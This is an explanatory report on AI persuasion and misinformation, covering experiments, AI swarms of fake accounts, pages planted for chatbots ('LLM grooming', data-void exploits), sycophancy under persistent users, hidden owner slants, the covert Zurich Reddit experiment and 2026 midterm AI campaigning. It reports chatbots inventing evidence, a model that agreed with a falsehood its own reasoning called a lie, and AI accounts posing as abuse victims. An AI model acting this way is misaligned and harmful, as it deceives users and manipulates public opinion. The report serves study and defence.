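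Hugo Mercier argues that people are, if anything, too hard to persuade. His argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have evolved to stop listening. Communication could last only if listeners could reject most harmful messages. Most attempts at mass persuasion, from propaganda to advertising, have also had disappointing results, which supports his view. People do hold false beliefs, but often because those beliefs feel intuitively right, and they also reject many true claims.

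Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that AI changes minds through evidence and argument, which should change a sensible person's mind, so AI's success at persuading people doesn't show that they are gullible. Most of the claims in the large political experiments were accurate. People also showed judgment by keeping right answers they were confident about and by hesitating to post new conspiracy beliefs in public.

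Chatbots also used made-up evidence to persuade undecided people to believe conspiracy theories, which is a difficulty for this view. Those people may well have been responding sensibly to the evidence they saw, but they couldn't tell which of it was real.

### Checking claims at the speed of a chatbot

In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds. If each claim took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 74 minutes.

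People can be vigilant without looking up every claim, because they can immediately reject an absurd one if they know enough about the subject. But an invented accident figure for an old bridge contradicts nothing that most people know. People could also judge the chatbot by its record, but Landes and colleagues found that a poor record made no difference, even when people had just seen it.

Yazan and colleagues found little sign that people check only the claims most likely to be wrong, which would save them time. They used a browser extension to record which sites people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot's answer was wrong, so checking seemed to be more of a personal habit than a response to a suspicious answer. Those who trusted chatbots visited these sites less.

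Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either, but consulting another AI did. The researchers deliberately chose questions with confusing search results, so ordinary searches may help more with other questions.

An AI's speed explains only part of why people believe it. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it kept most of its persuasive effect, so people evidently accept many unfamiliar claims even when they have more time to think.

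People may ask an AI to judge its own claims instead of checking them themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people who spent a month classifying news items as real or fake. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during sessions with AI help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. With so few participants, it is safer to conclude that the help built no lasting skill than that it made them worse.

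However, people can become more vigilant with experience. Maynard points out that people learned to distrust adverts and might also learn which features of AI-written text are poor signs of accuracy. Frequent users are more resistant, which may be an early sign of this. But people learn from a chatbot's mistakes only when they notice them, and nearly a third of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never opened an ordinary website to check.

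## How could false claims from AI reach millions of people?

False claims from AI could reach millions of people through fake accounts run by AI, or through the chatbots people already consult. Covert networks of such accounts are still mostly a forecast, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. In tests, chatbots usually reject falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked. They do worse when reliable sources are scarce or when a user keeps insisting on a mistake.

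### Covert accounts and fake agreement

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a propagandist on social media first has to find an audience, which is hard. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers later found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate the limits of human labour, which is costly and slow to adapt, and argues that AI could overcome them.

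Researchers define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can plan and act without step-by-step instructions) with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

Suppose someone running a group of AI agents wants a city to believe that most residents support closing an old bridge to cars. The agents would map the city's online groups, then join them under invented names and chat about everyday things for weeks. Later they would bring up the bridge in terms that suit each group, such as children's safety among parents and repair bills among drivers. They would click "like" on one another's posts, note which messages got the best response, and write more of that kind. Older networks of fake accounts were often detected because they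 posted similar text at similar times. Agents with different styles and schedules would be harder to detect.

The fake residents would persuade mainly through their numbers. If 30 of the 100 real residents in a discussion support closing the bridge, and 100 agents join them, 130 of the 200 accounts (65%) will seem to support it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. In the chatbot experiments, appeals to what others think worked less well than facts. But those experiments did not test the effect of seeing dozens of apparent neighbours agree, which is much stronger than one chatbot's claim that others agree.

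Some parts of a swarm already exist. Models can write propaganda that is nearly as persuasive as propaganda written by people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that small open models on ordinary computers can make it faster and cheaper to write short political posts in the voice of an invented person. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports leftover AI instructions in articles on 50 of the 84 websites in one influence campaign, including a note about presenting Putin positively. These leftovers are good evidence that the campaign used AI to write in bulk, but they don't show that AI agents coordinated with one another.

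The remaining claims are forecasts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues see no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgment while AI produces content in volume, translates it and keeps personas consistent. The 2025 paper also presents its harms as conditional, and suggests that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets. Nobody has shown that a swarm can win a large audience, which the 2016 campaign failed to do.

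### Instructions from the owner

An AI assistant has a ready audience because users come to it with questions. The company that runs it can add standing instructions that users don't normally see, and could use them to slant its answers on a subject. The company also controls the safeguards, so they offer little protection against this.

In the closest test so far, an eight-week experiment, an assistant with hidden instructions moved people's views by the equivalent of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale. If four million voters in an electorate of ten million used such an assistant, the average across the electorate would move by less than half a point. That would matter only in a very close vote, but the assistant's owner could do it with a few lines of hidden instructions.

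Owners also risk losing influence if users notice a slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This should discourage owners from obvious slants, but not from slants that users can't see.

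### Pages planted for chatbots to find

People who don't own an assistant can still publish pages for it to read. The best-known suspected case is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles across more than 190 websites in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The network mostly copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and few people visit its sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming.

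Chatbots might find pages containing false claims when they search the web, or developers might train the next model on those pages, so that it learns the claims.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in about a third of their answers. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, including five of NewsGuard's questions. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the answers that cited one were about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable information online that a chatbot uses whatever it finds.

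A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a term that nobody else has written about. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children, when the only pages about it come from people trying to sell it.

Guerra and colleagues published one page on each of 56 poorly covered topics, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a site that search engines already indexed or that the researchers had submitted for indexing. When a chatbot used or cited a page's content, it gave a warning only 26.8% of the time, so about one answer in five passed on planted content without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

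A single page can therefore be enough to influence an answer, but people also have to ask about the subject. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already given people the keywords, and did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children. To mislead millions this way, a campaign would first have to make millions curious about Ulvexa, and the chatbot would then make an existing rumour more believable.

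Models also give a lot of weight to sources that look authoritative. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to questions that four recent models could answer correctly. The models accepted a claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when the user just stated it. These sources existed only as text in the prompt, but a planted web page that looks authoritative could gain the same advantage.

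A government that controls its country's media may influence chatbots without targeting them. Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

### How chatbots and search engines handled propaganda

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with the search results people would otherwise use. They chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared after November 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected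 the results from four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question, as did Google's AI summary. To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search engine only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed least often and AI summaries most often.

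Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of the ones they covered. But Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and Google showed one for all but three. Summaries also reach people who never chose to ask an AI, and Google's users can't turn them off.

Both standards are lenient. A search engine passed if it showed one good link among several bad ones, even though a reader might click on a bad one. A chatbot could avoid the worst rating by adding a caveat late in its answer. Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a report from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair point about how often people see these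 falsehoods, but it is less relevant to how products handle them.

An earlier result looked much worse. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. But refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero after chatbots gained web search, according to The Decoder, so the share of false claims they debunked must have risen from about 51% to 65%. Web search made chatbots more willing to answer, so they gave more true answers as well as more false ones. The 2026 test used different questions, so its higher score isn't firm evidence of further progress.

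AI assistants also misinform people when nobody has planted false claims for them to repeat. In a European Broadcasting Union study, journalists checked more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. ASIS International reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major problems with accuracy. These errors probably reach more people than foreign propaganda, although they don't all push opinion in the same direction.

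### Giving way to a mistaken user

A chatbot may start with the right answer and abandon it when the user disagrees. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to go along with the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same claim. Four corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance.

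Those models are old, but newer ones also give in to persistent users. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI played a user who was sure of something false and made a new argument each time the model disagreed. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the false belief as a general truth after 5 and 25 turns, across 100 questions.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
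| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

The table includes the 2% to 8% of questions that the models got wrong from the start, so lack of knowledge explains few of the failures. In one conversation, DeepSeek correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but on the twelfth turn it agreed with the user that the lights weigh cars. In its reasoning before that reply, it described agreeing as a lie. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in at least half of the cases they analysed.

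Few people will argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about traffic lights, and those who do already hold the false belief. A chatbot that gives in to such arguments mostly confirms users' existing mistakes, so this failure matters on a mass scale only when many users share the same mistake, such as a false belief about a vaccine.

Making models less likely to accept users' mistakes may also make them less likely to accept good corrections. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also accepted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and half of the suggestions were correct.

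### Effects on public life

Misleading people about what others think can do harm even if it changes nobody's mind about the issue. A council may close a bridge if it believes that 65% of residents want it closed, when only 30% do. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think this risk is serious in countries where few people are online. About 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so a swarm of AI-run accounts would reach a smaller share of the public there directly. But those it reached would include many journalists, officials and politicians, who might mistake an online consensus for national opinion. Radio talk shows could then spread the claims to people offline, who might never see a correction posted online.

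Fake agreement also makes it harder to learn from what many people think. A group's combined judgment is often more accurate than one expert's, but only if its members judge separately. Someone who reads 100 posts from a single operator may mistake one opinion for 100 separate ones.

People who know that many accounts might be fake could start to doubt the real ones too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users may accuse genuine opponents of being bots, and that some propagandists may welcome being exposed because it spreads confusion. Ordinary people could lose their audience if readers turn to celebrities and officials whose identity they trust. However, the public could become better informed if people rely more on professional journalism.

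Warnings about AI can add to the distrust. Alyukov and colleagues cite research finding that alarm about disinformation lowered trust in the media and made people more sceptical of accurate content. This could leave people worse informed. In the NPR test, someone who stopped using chatbots for fear of Russian propaganda and went back to a search engine would have been slightly more likely to find only the propaganda.

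Influence could also become concentrated among those with the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with access to the most capable AI could defeat rivals who have a stronger case or more talented advocates. The companies that supply the models have a different kind of power, because one change to a popular assistant reaches all its users at once, whereas the mistakes and biases of human campaigners vary from person to person.

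How much control suppliers have over persuasion depends on how much more persuasive the best models are than the rest. A model small enough to run on a laptop has already matched an older version of GPT-4o at persuasion, so many groups could soon afford a highly persuasive model. That would weaken the suppliers' control, but it would also let anyone who wants to run fake accounts use the same kind of model.

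### What cheap advocacy could do for citizens

The same low costs could help people who have a good case and little money. A residents' association that can't afford canvassers could offer a chatbot to explain its plan for the bridge and answer objections at any hour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, AI raised about three times as much for a children's charity as professional canvassers did. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language take part in politics, provided the tools are clearly identified as AI.

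Chatbots can also give people accurate information they would struggle to find. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking, available only in Turkish, of a conspiracy theory. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) describes a test in which every model rejected all eleven vaccination myths, even when the question came from a convinced believer. The answers were often hard to read, though, and the test did not include users who kept arguing.

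Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest campaigns can simply match dishonest ones. Social media tends to reward outrage and fear, and honest groups won't impersonate people. This disadvantage is smaller in conversation than in a news feed. Chatbots have debunked conspiracy theories about as effectively as they promoted them, and made far fewer false claims when debunking. A small group will find it harder to get people to open its chatbot at all, however good its arguments are, because a large company's assistant is already on their phones.

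## Has AI persuasion changed opinion outside experiments?

There is no good evidence that AI has changed public opinion on a mass scale outside experiments. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million showing adverts made with AI, and the party that spent most of it did badly. Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters, but few voters replied. The clearest sign that AI can persuade people in ordinary life comes from a covert experiment on Reddit, in a forum where people ask others to challenge their views. Much less is known about the effect of AI assistants, which people already consult by choice, unlike adverts and campaign texts.

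### Why more misinformation may not mean more belief

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. It considered the fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more tailored to individuals.

On quantity, they argued that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people read. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them, and a small, very active group reads most. People in that group have no special access to misinformation, but they are more likely to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and so to look for it. Conspiracy theories are also easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

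Better-written falsehoods would have a similarly limited reach, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. Journalists can also use AI to make their articles more appealing. If people read 50 accurate articles for every false one, and AI makes both kinds 10% more appealing, they will read 50 more accurate articles for each extra false one. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation.

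AI can tailor messages to individuals, but it doesn't make delivering them cheaper. Later experiments also support doubts about how much tailoring helps, since personal details made chatbots only slightly more persuasive.

The argument about demand works well for articles and social media posts but less well for chatbots, because someone who asks an assistant about a vaccine wants an answer and can get a false one without wanting misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set this case aside. They saw no clear way for a chatbot's mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society, a reasonable view in 2023 but harder to hold now that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. They also left out chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which they called entirely speculative. Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they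 accepted that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

### The price of attention

By 2026, experiments had shown that chatbots can persuade, and sceptics had adjusted their case. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that people in an experiment have signed up for a long conversation and tend to trust the AI by default, while a canvasser must first keep people from closing the door.

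Cost estimates support this. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues calculated that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $1 million could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, or 10,000 without it. The saving is useful but modest for a technology that writes arguments at almost no cost, presumably because most of the money still goes on finding people who will listen.

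A persuaded voter may also change back. If the effect shrinks to about a seventh of its original size over several months, as it did in the longest laboratory follow-up, each voter who stays persuaded would cost roughly $330 to $510. Traditional persuasion fades too, so this is more a reason for campaigns to wait until shortly before the vote than a reason to prefer canvassers.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

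Tadepalli's main test is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. The group's running total was about $20 million in May, just under $80 million in early September, and $137 million by late October, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

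The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) adds up estimates of what sponsors paid to show adverts that carried an AI disclaimer, that journalists had reported on, or that contained images the project's coders recognised as AI-made. The total is almost certainly too low, because no federal rule makes campaigns disclose their use of AI, and 69% of the adverts found by September had no disclaimer.

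The total overstates AI persuasion, though, because it includes the whole cost of showing an advert that AI only "enhanced", even if a person wrote every word. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts all advertising for these elections at more than $7 billion, so the AI adverts accounted for less than 3%.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 elections, according to Deck (2026). That implies they spent about $60,000 or less in 2024. The increase shows how fast campaigns adopted the technology, but it isn't evidence that the ads worked. According to Tadepalli, the campaigns themselves admitted that the ads hadn't worked very well.

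In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists intend to keep using AI. They think campaigns are still learning how to use it and have much left to try. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, which are fake videos of people doing or saying things they never did. His victory shows that the deepfakes didn't decide that race, but they may still have lost him votes.

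### Chatbots that text voters

Text messages from chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested, because voters can reply and argue. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and that 10% to 20% of respondents stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, which reports that a growing number of campaigns text voters this way. They include the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

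Other campaigns had similar results. Before an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells the technology, gives a higher figure. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, he says that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also says the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if the firm texted each person several times.

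All these numbers come from campaigns or their suppliers, and they measure replies rather than changes in opinion. Conversation length is also hard to interpret, because someone who answers a text, makes dinner and then answers another counts as "engaged" for an hour but may have read for only two minutes.

The low response may have little to do with AI. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that AI can "rescue channels that people already hate". Also, a human usually writes the first text and the AI takes over only when someone replies, so the 98% who ignored the message in Tadepalli's example may not have seen anything the chatbot wrote. The 1.7% response rate is therefore a useful estimate of how many people will talk to a campaign's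 chatbot, but it doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot will persuade.

### What the election results can show

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI adverts, so if the adverts had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

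This is decent evidence against a huge effect, such as AI adverts moving the country by five points in the final week, but poor evidence about anything smaller. Polls can miss for many reasons, including wrong guesses about who will vote, and an advert that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls. Republicans might also have lost by more without the adverts. And since the AI adverts made up less than 3% of advertising, even if they were twice as persuasive as ordinary ones, they would have had about the same effect as raising total spending by less than 3%, which would be too small to detect in a four-point polling error.

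The adverts may also have turned voters against the candidates who ran them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* warns of growing evidence that such adverts can backfire, and notes that Americans are deeply sceptical of AI. Andrew Cuomo, for example, was widely criticised for the AI-made adverts he ran against Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race. An election result can't show whether adverts went unnoticed or won some voters and put off as many others.

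Most importantly, the strongest laboratory results come from chatbots that answer people's objections for ten minutes or more, which a video advert with AI-made pictures does not do. Democrats, including Parsi, also used chatbots in 2026, but few people replied. The Democrats' success therefore shouldn't be counted as evidence against conversational AI or credited to the chatbots.

### Influence operations that investigators caught

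Foreign propagandists have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and they have had access to the same models. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report, described by Tadepalli, covered five operations. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Because nobody else was replying to their posts, many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies.

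Those operations used much weaker models than the ones that later beat champion debaters. Better arguments would probably not have helped, though, because the posts had so few readers. A low score on the scale means that mass persuasion is very unlikely to have happened. A high score would be weaker evidence of persuasion, because it would show only that a message had spread, and people may share a message or argue about it without believing it.

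More seriously, investigators can study only the operations they catch. Suppose they catch 80% of 15 clumsy operations and 20% of five careful ones. They will catch 12 clumsy operations and one careful one. A reader of their reports would think that one operation in 13 is careful, when the true share is one in four. OpenAI also can't see what propagandists do with open models on their own computers.

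This bias has limits. A careful operator can conceal who runs a campaign, but not a message that reaches millions of people, and journalists and researchers would probably ask where it came from. The reports are therefore better evidence against a very large success than against a moderate one, especially one in a small country or on a local issue.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of sockpuppets (fake accounts that pose as independent people) arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli's personal impression is that their stock phrases probably didn't change anyone's mind. That may be right, but the same bias applies, because the accounts that people recognise as bots are the unconvincing ones.

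### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment, using GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research group Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users for changing people's minds.

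In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors read GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics and placed them at about the 78th percentile. Linch suggests that laboratory tests understate what a model can do. The two results might also differ because the contractors judged the quality of an argument, while the Zurich researchers counted people who had changed their minds.

The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These lies may explain part of the accounts' success, because readers often give more weight to someone with firsthand experience of the topic. The experiment can't show how much the lies contributed without a comparison group of accounts that made the same arguments but told the truth about themselves.

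A percentile is also a rank, not a measure of how many people the accounts persuaded. If most users of the forum rarely change anyone's mind, an account could outrank nearly all of them and still fail most of the time. The researchers also didn't have to compete for attention, because the forum's users had asked for counterarguments and were waiting to read them. A bot that posted arguments where nobody had asked for them would probably do much worse.

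The experiment was unethical because users of ChangeMyView, unlike volunteers in a laboratory study, didn't know they were taking part and so couldn't choose to leave. Some may have offered sympathy, or described their own experience of abuse, to a victim who didn't exist. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but finds it more informative for that reason, since anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will probably be unethical too. The point about realism is fair, but it doesn't justify the method. The researchers could have asked the forum's moderators and users to agree in advance that some accounts over the next few months might be AI. People would have been a little more suspicious and the result a little less realistic, but nobody would have been a test subject without knowing it.

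### How good is AI at persuasion overall?

Linch weighs the laboratory results against what has happened in the world, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability lies between that of the median human and that of the median professional. This is lower than the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers might suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships, spreading new ideologies and changing what a whole society thinks is worth discussing. A model can be the best in the world at a 14-minute typed argument and still be mediocre at most of these.

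Linch, with moderate uncertainty, also trusts the general impression of AI's effects in the world more than the small number of experiments. How far to follow that judgment depends on what one wants to predict. The poor results in the field are the better guide to how a campaign will do when it has to find its own audience. They are a worse guide to how a chatbot will affect someone who is already talking to it, because the field evidence includes few such conversations.

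Both kinds of evidence are also somewhat out of date. Experiments take months to run and publish, and campaigns that had barely used chatbots before 2026 were still working out how to use them. Convos, a company that supplies chatbots for texting, told NPR that it had worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than 100 in 2026.

### A million text messages

By a rough calculation, the low reply rate would reduce a campaign's average effect to a fraction of a point. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% of them reply and talk to its chatbot, and each conversation has the same effect as in the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders, 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points some months later. The average shift across the million voters would be 1.7% of those figures, or about 0.22 points immediately and 0.03 points months later.

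The calculation assumes that:

- everyone who replies has a full conversation, like the participants in the experiments
- the people who reply are as easy to persuade as those participants
- the text has no effect on people who ignore it
- nobody who changes their mind goes on to persuade anyone else
- the other side doesn't respond.

Most of these assumptions probably make the estimate too high. Many people who reply to a campaign are likely to be existing supporters, or opponents who want to insult it. If only 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for a real conversation, the immediate shift is 0.02 to 0.04 points. The 12.9-point figure also came from British policy questions, whereas chatbots moved American voters' views of presidential candidates by at most 4 points.

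The effect might fade more slowly than the calculation assumes. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But even if the effect didn't fade at all, the average would stay at 0.22 points.

People can move on an opinion scale without changing their vote. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, about one person in ten named a different choice after the conversation. If the same share of the 17,000 switched from one candidate to the other, those 1,700 people would change the gap between the candidates by 3,400 votes, which could decide a very close race. But the chatbot would have to be unusually persuasive and the text sent unusually close to the election, because a vote cast months later would reflect little of the effect.

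An effect this small would also be very hard to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of voters who did and didn't get the text would need about 200,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.22-point difference. Ordinary polls question about a thousand people. The lack of visible effects in 2026 is therefore what one would expect if chatbots worked as well as they do in the laboratory but hardly anyone talked to them.

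### Assistants that people already consult

The estimate is very different for an assistant that people open every day, because its owner doesn't have to persuade them to start a conversation. The table applies the same laboratory effects to a million people in four situations.

| Situation | People who have the conversation | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
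|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign text, 10% to 20% of those who reply keep talking | 1,700 to 3,400 | 0.02 to 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| Campaign text, everyone who replies keeps talking | 17,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Daily assistant, one person in ten discusses the issue | 100,000 | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| Daily assistant, half discuss the issue | 500,000 | 6.45 | 0.95 |

Daily use also leaves persuasion less time to fade before an election. A campaign's only conversation with a voter may take place months before the vote, but someone who uses an assistant every day may talk to it the night before.

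The bottom two rows describe a popular assistant that a company has made argue openly for one side with every user who raises an issue. No company is known to have done this, and users and journalists would notice quickly. A hidden slant is more plausible but seems much weaker. Going by the eight-week experiment, it would move the average by less than half a point if half of the million used the assistant. That is still about twice the result for the campaign text.

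Some voters ask AI assistants for political advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman who asked Claude how to vote in the Los Angeles mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude sent her links to voter guides and advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman. The newspaper suggests that the 2026 midterms may have been the first American elections in which a meaningful number of voters used AI this way.

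Campaigns are paying attention to chatbots. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots often cite old YouTube interviews and advised candidates to state their positions clearly online so that chatbots would find them. Some Democratic tools monitor chatbots' answers and recommend changes to candidates. NOTUS looked for similar tools on the right and found none.

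None of this shows that assistants have misled voters or changed how they vote. The woman in Los Angeles told Claude what she wanted, and it may just have helped her get it. If assistants advise each voter according to what that voter wants, much of the effect will cancel out across the electorate, but the effect of a slant built into the model would not.

Developers are in the best position to measure this, since they could randomly give some users a slightly different version of an assistant and survey everyone afterwards. But to test whether a slant changes votes, they would have to give slanted answers to real voters before an election. If they did this without the voters' consent, they would be repeating the Zurich experiment on a much larger scale.

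## Can warnings, training and corrections protect people?

A short warning can reduce how much a chatbot shifts people's political opinions, and a conversation with an accurate chatbot can weaken a conspiracy belief for at least two months. Training people to spot manipulation has had more mixed results, and some of it may teach them to doubt true claims as well as false ones. An ideal defence would improve discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, but the trials of chatbot warnings didn't measure it.

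### Warning people before they chat

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short notice before talking to a chatbot. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

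In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with 1,216 people, such as whether more emphasis on traditional family ties would reduce the country's problems. The model argued against each person's starting view, or for a random side if the person was near the middle. Opinions moved 48.1% less among people who had seen a warning (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

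On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points. By these averages, the reduction is a quarter, not a half. The two averages probably weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

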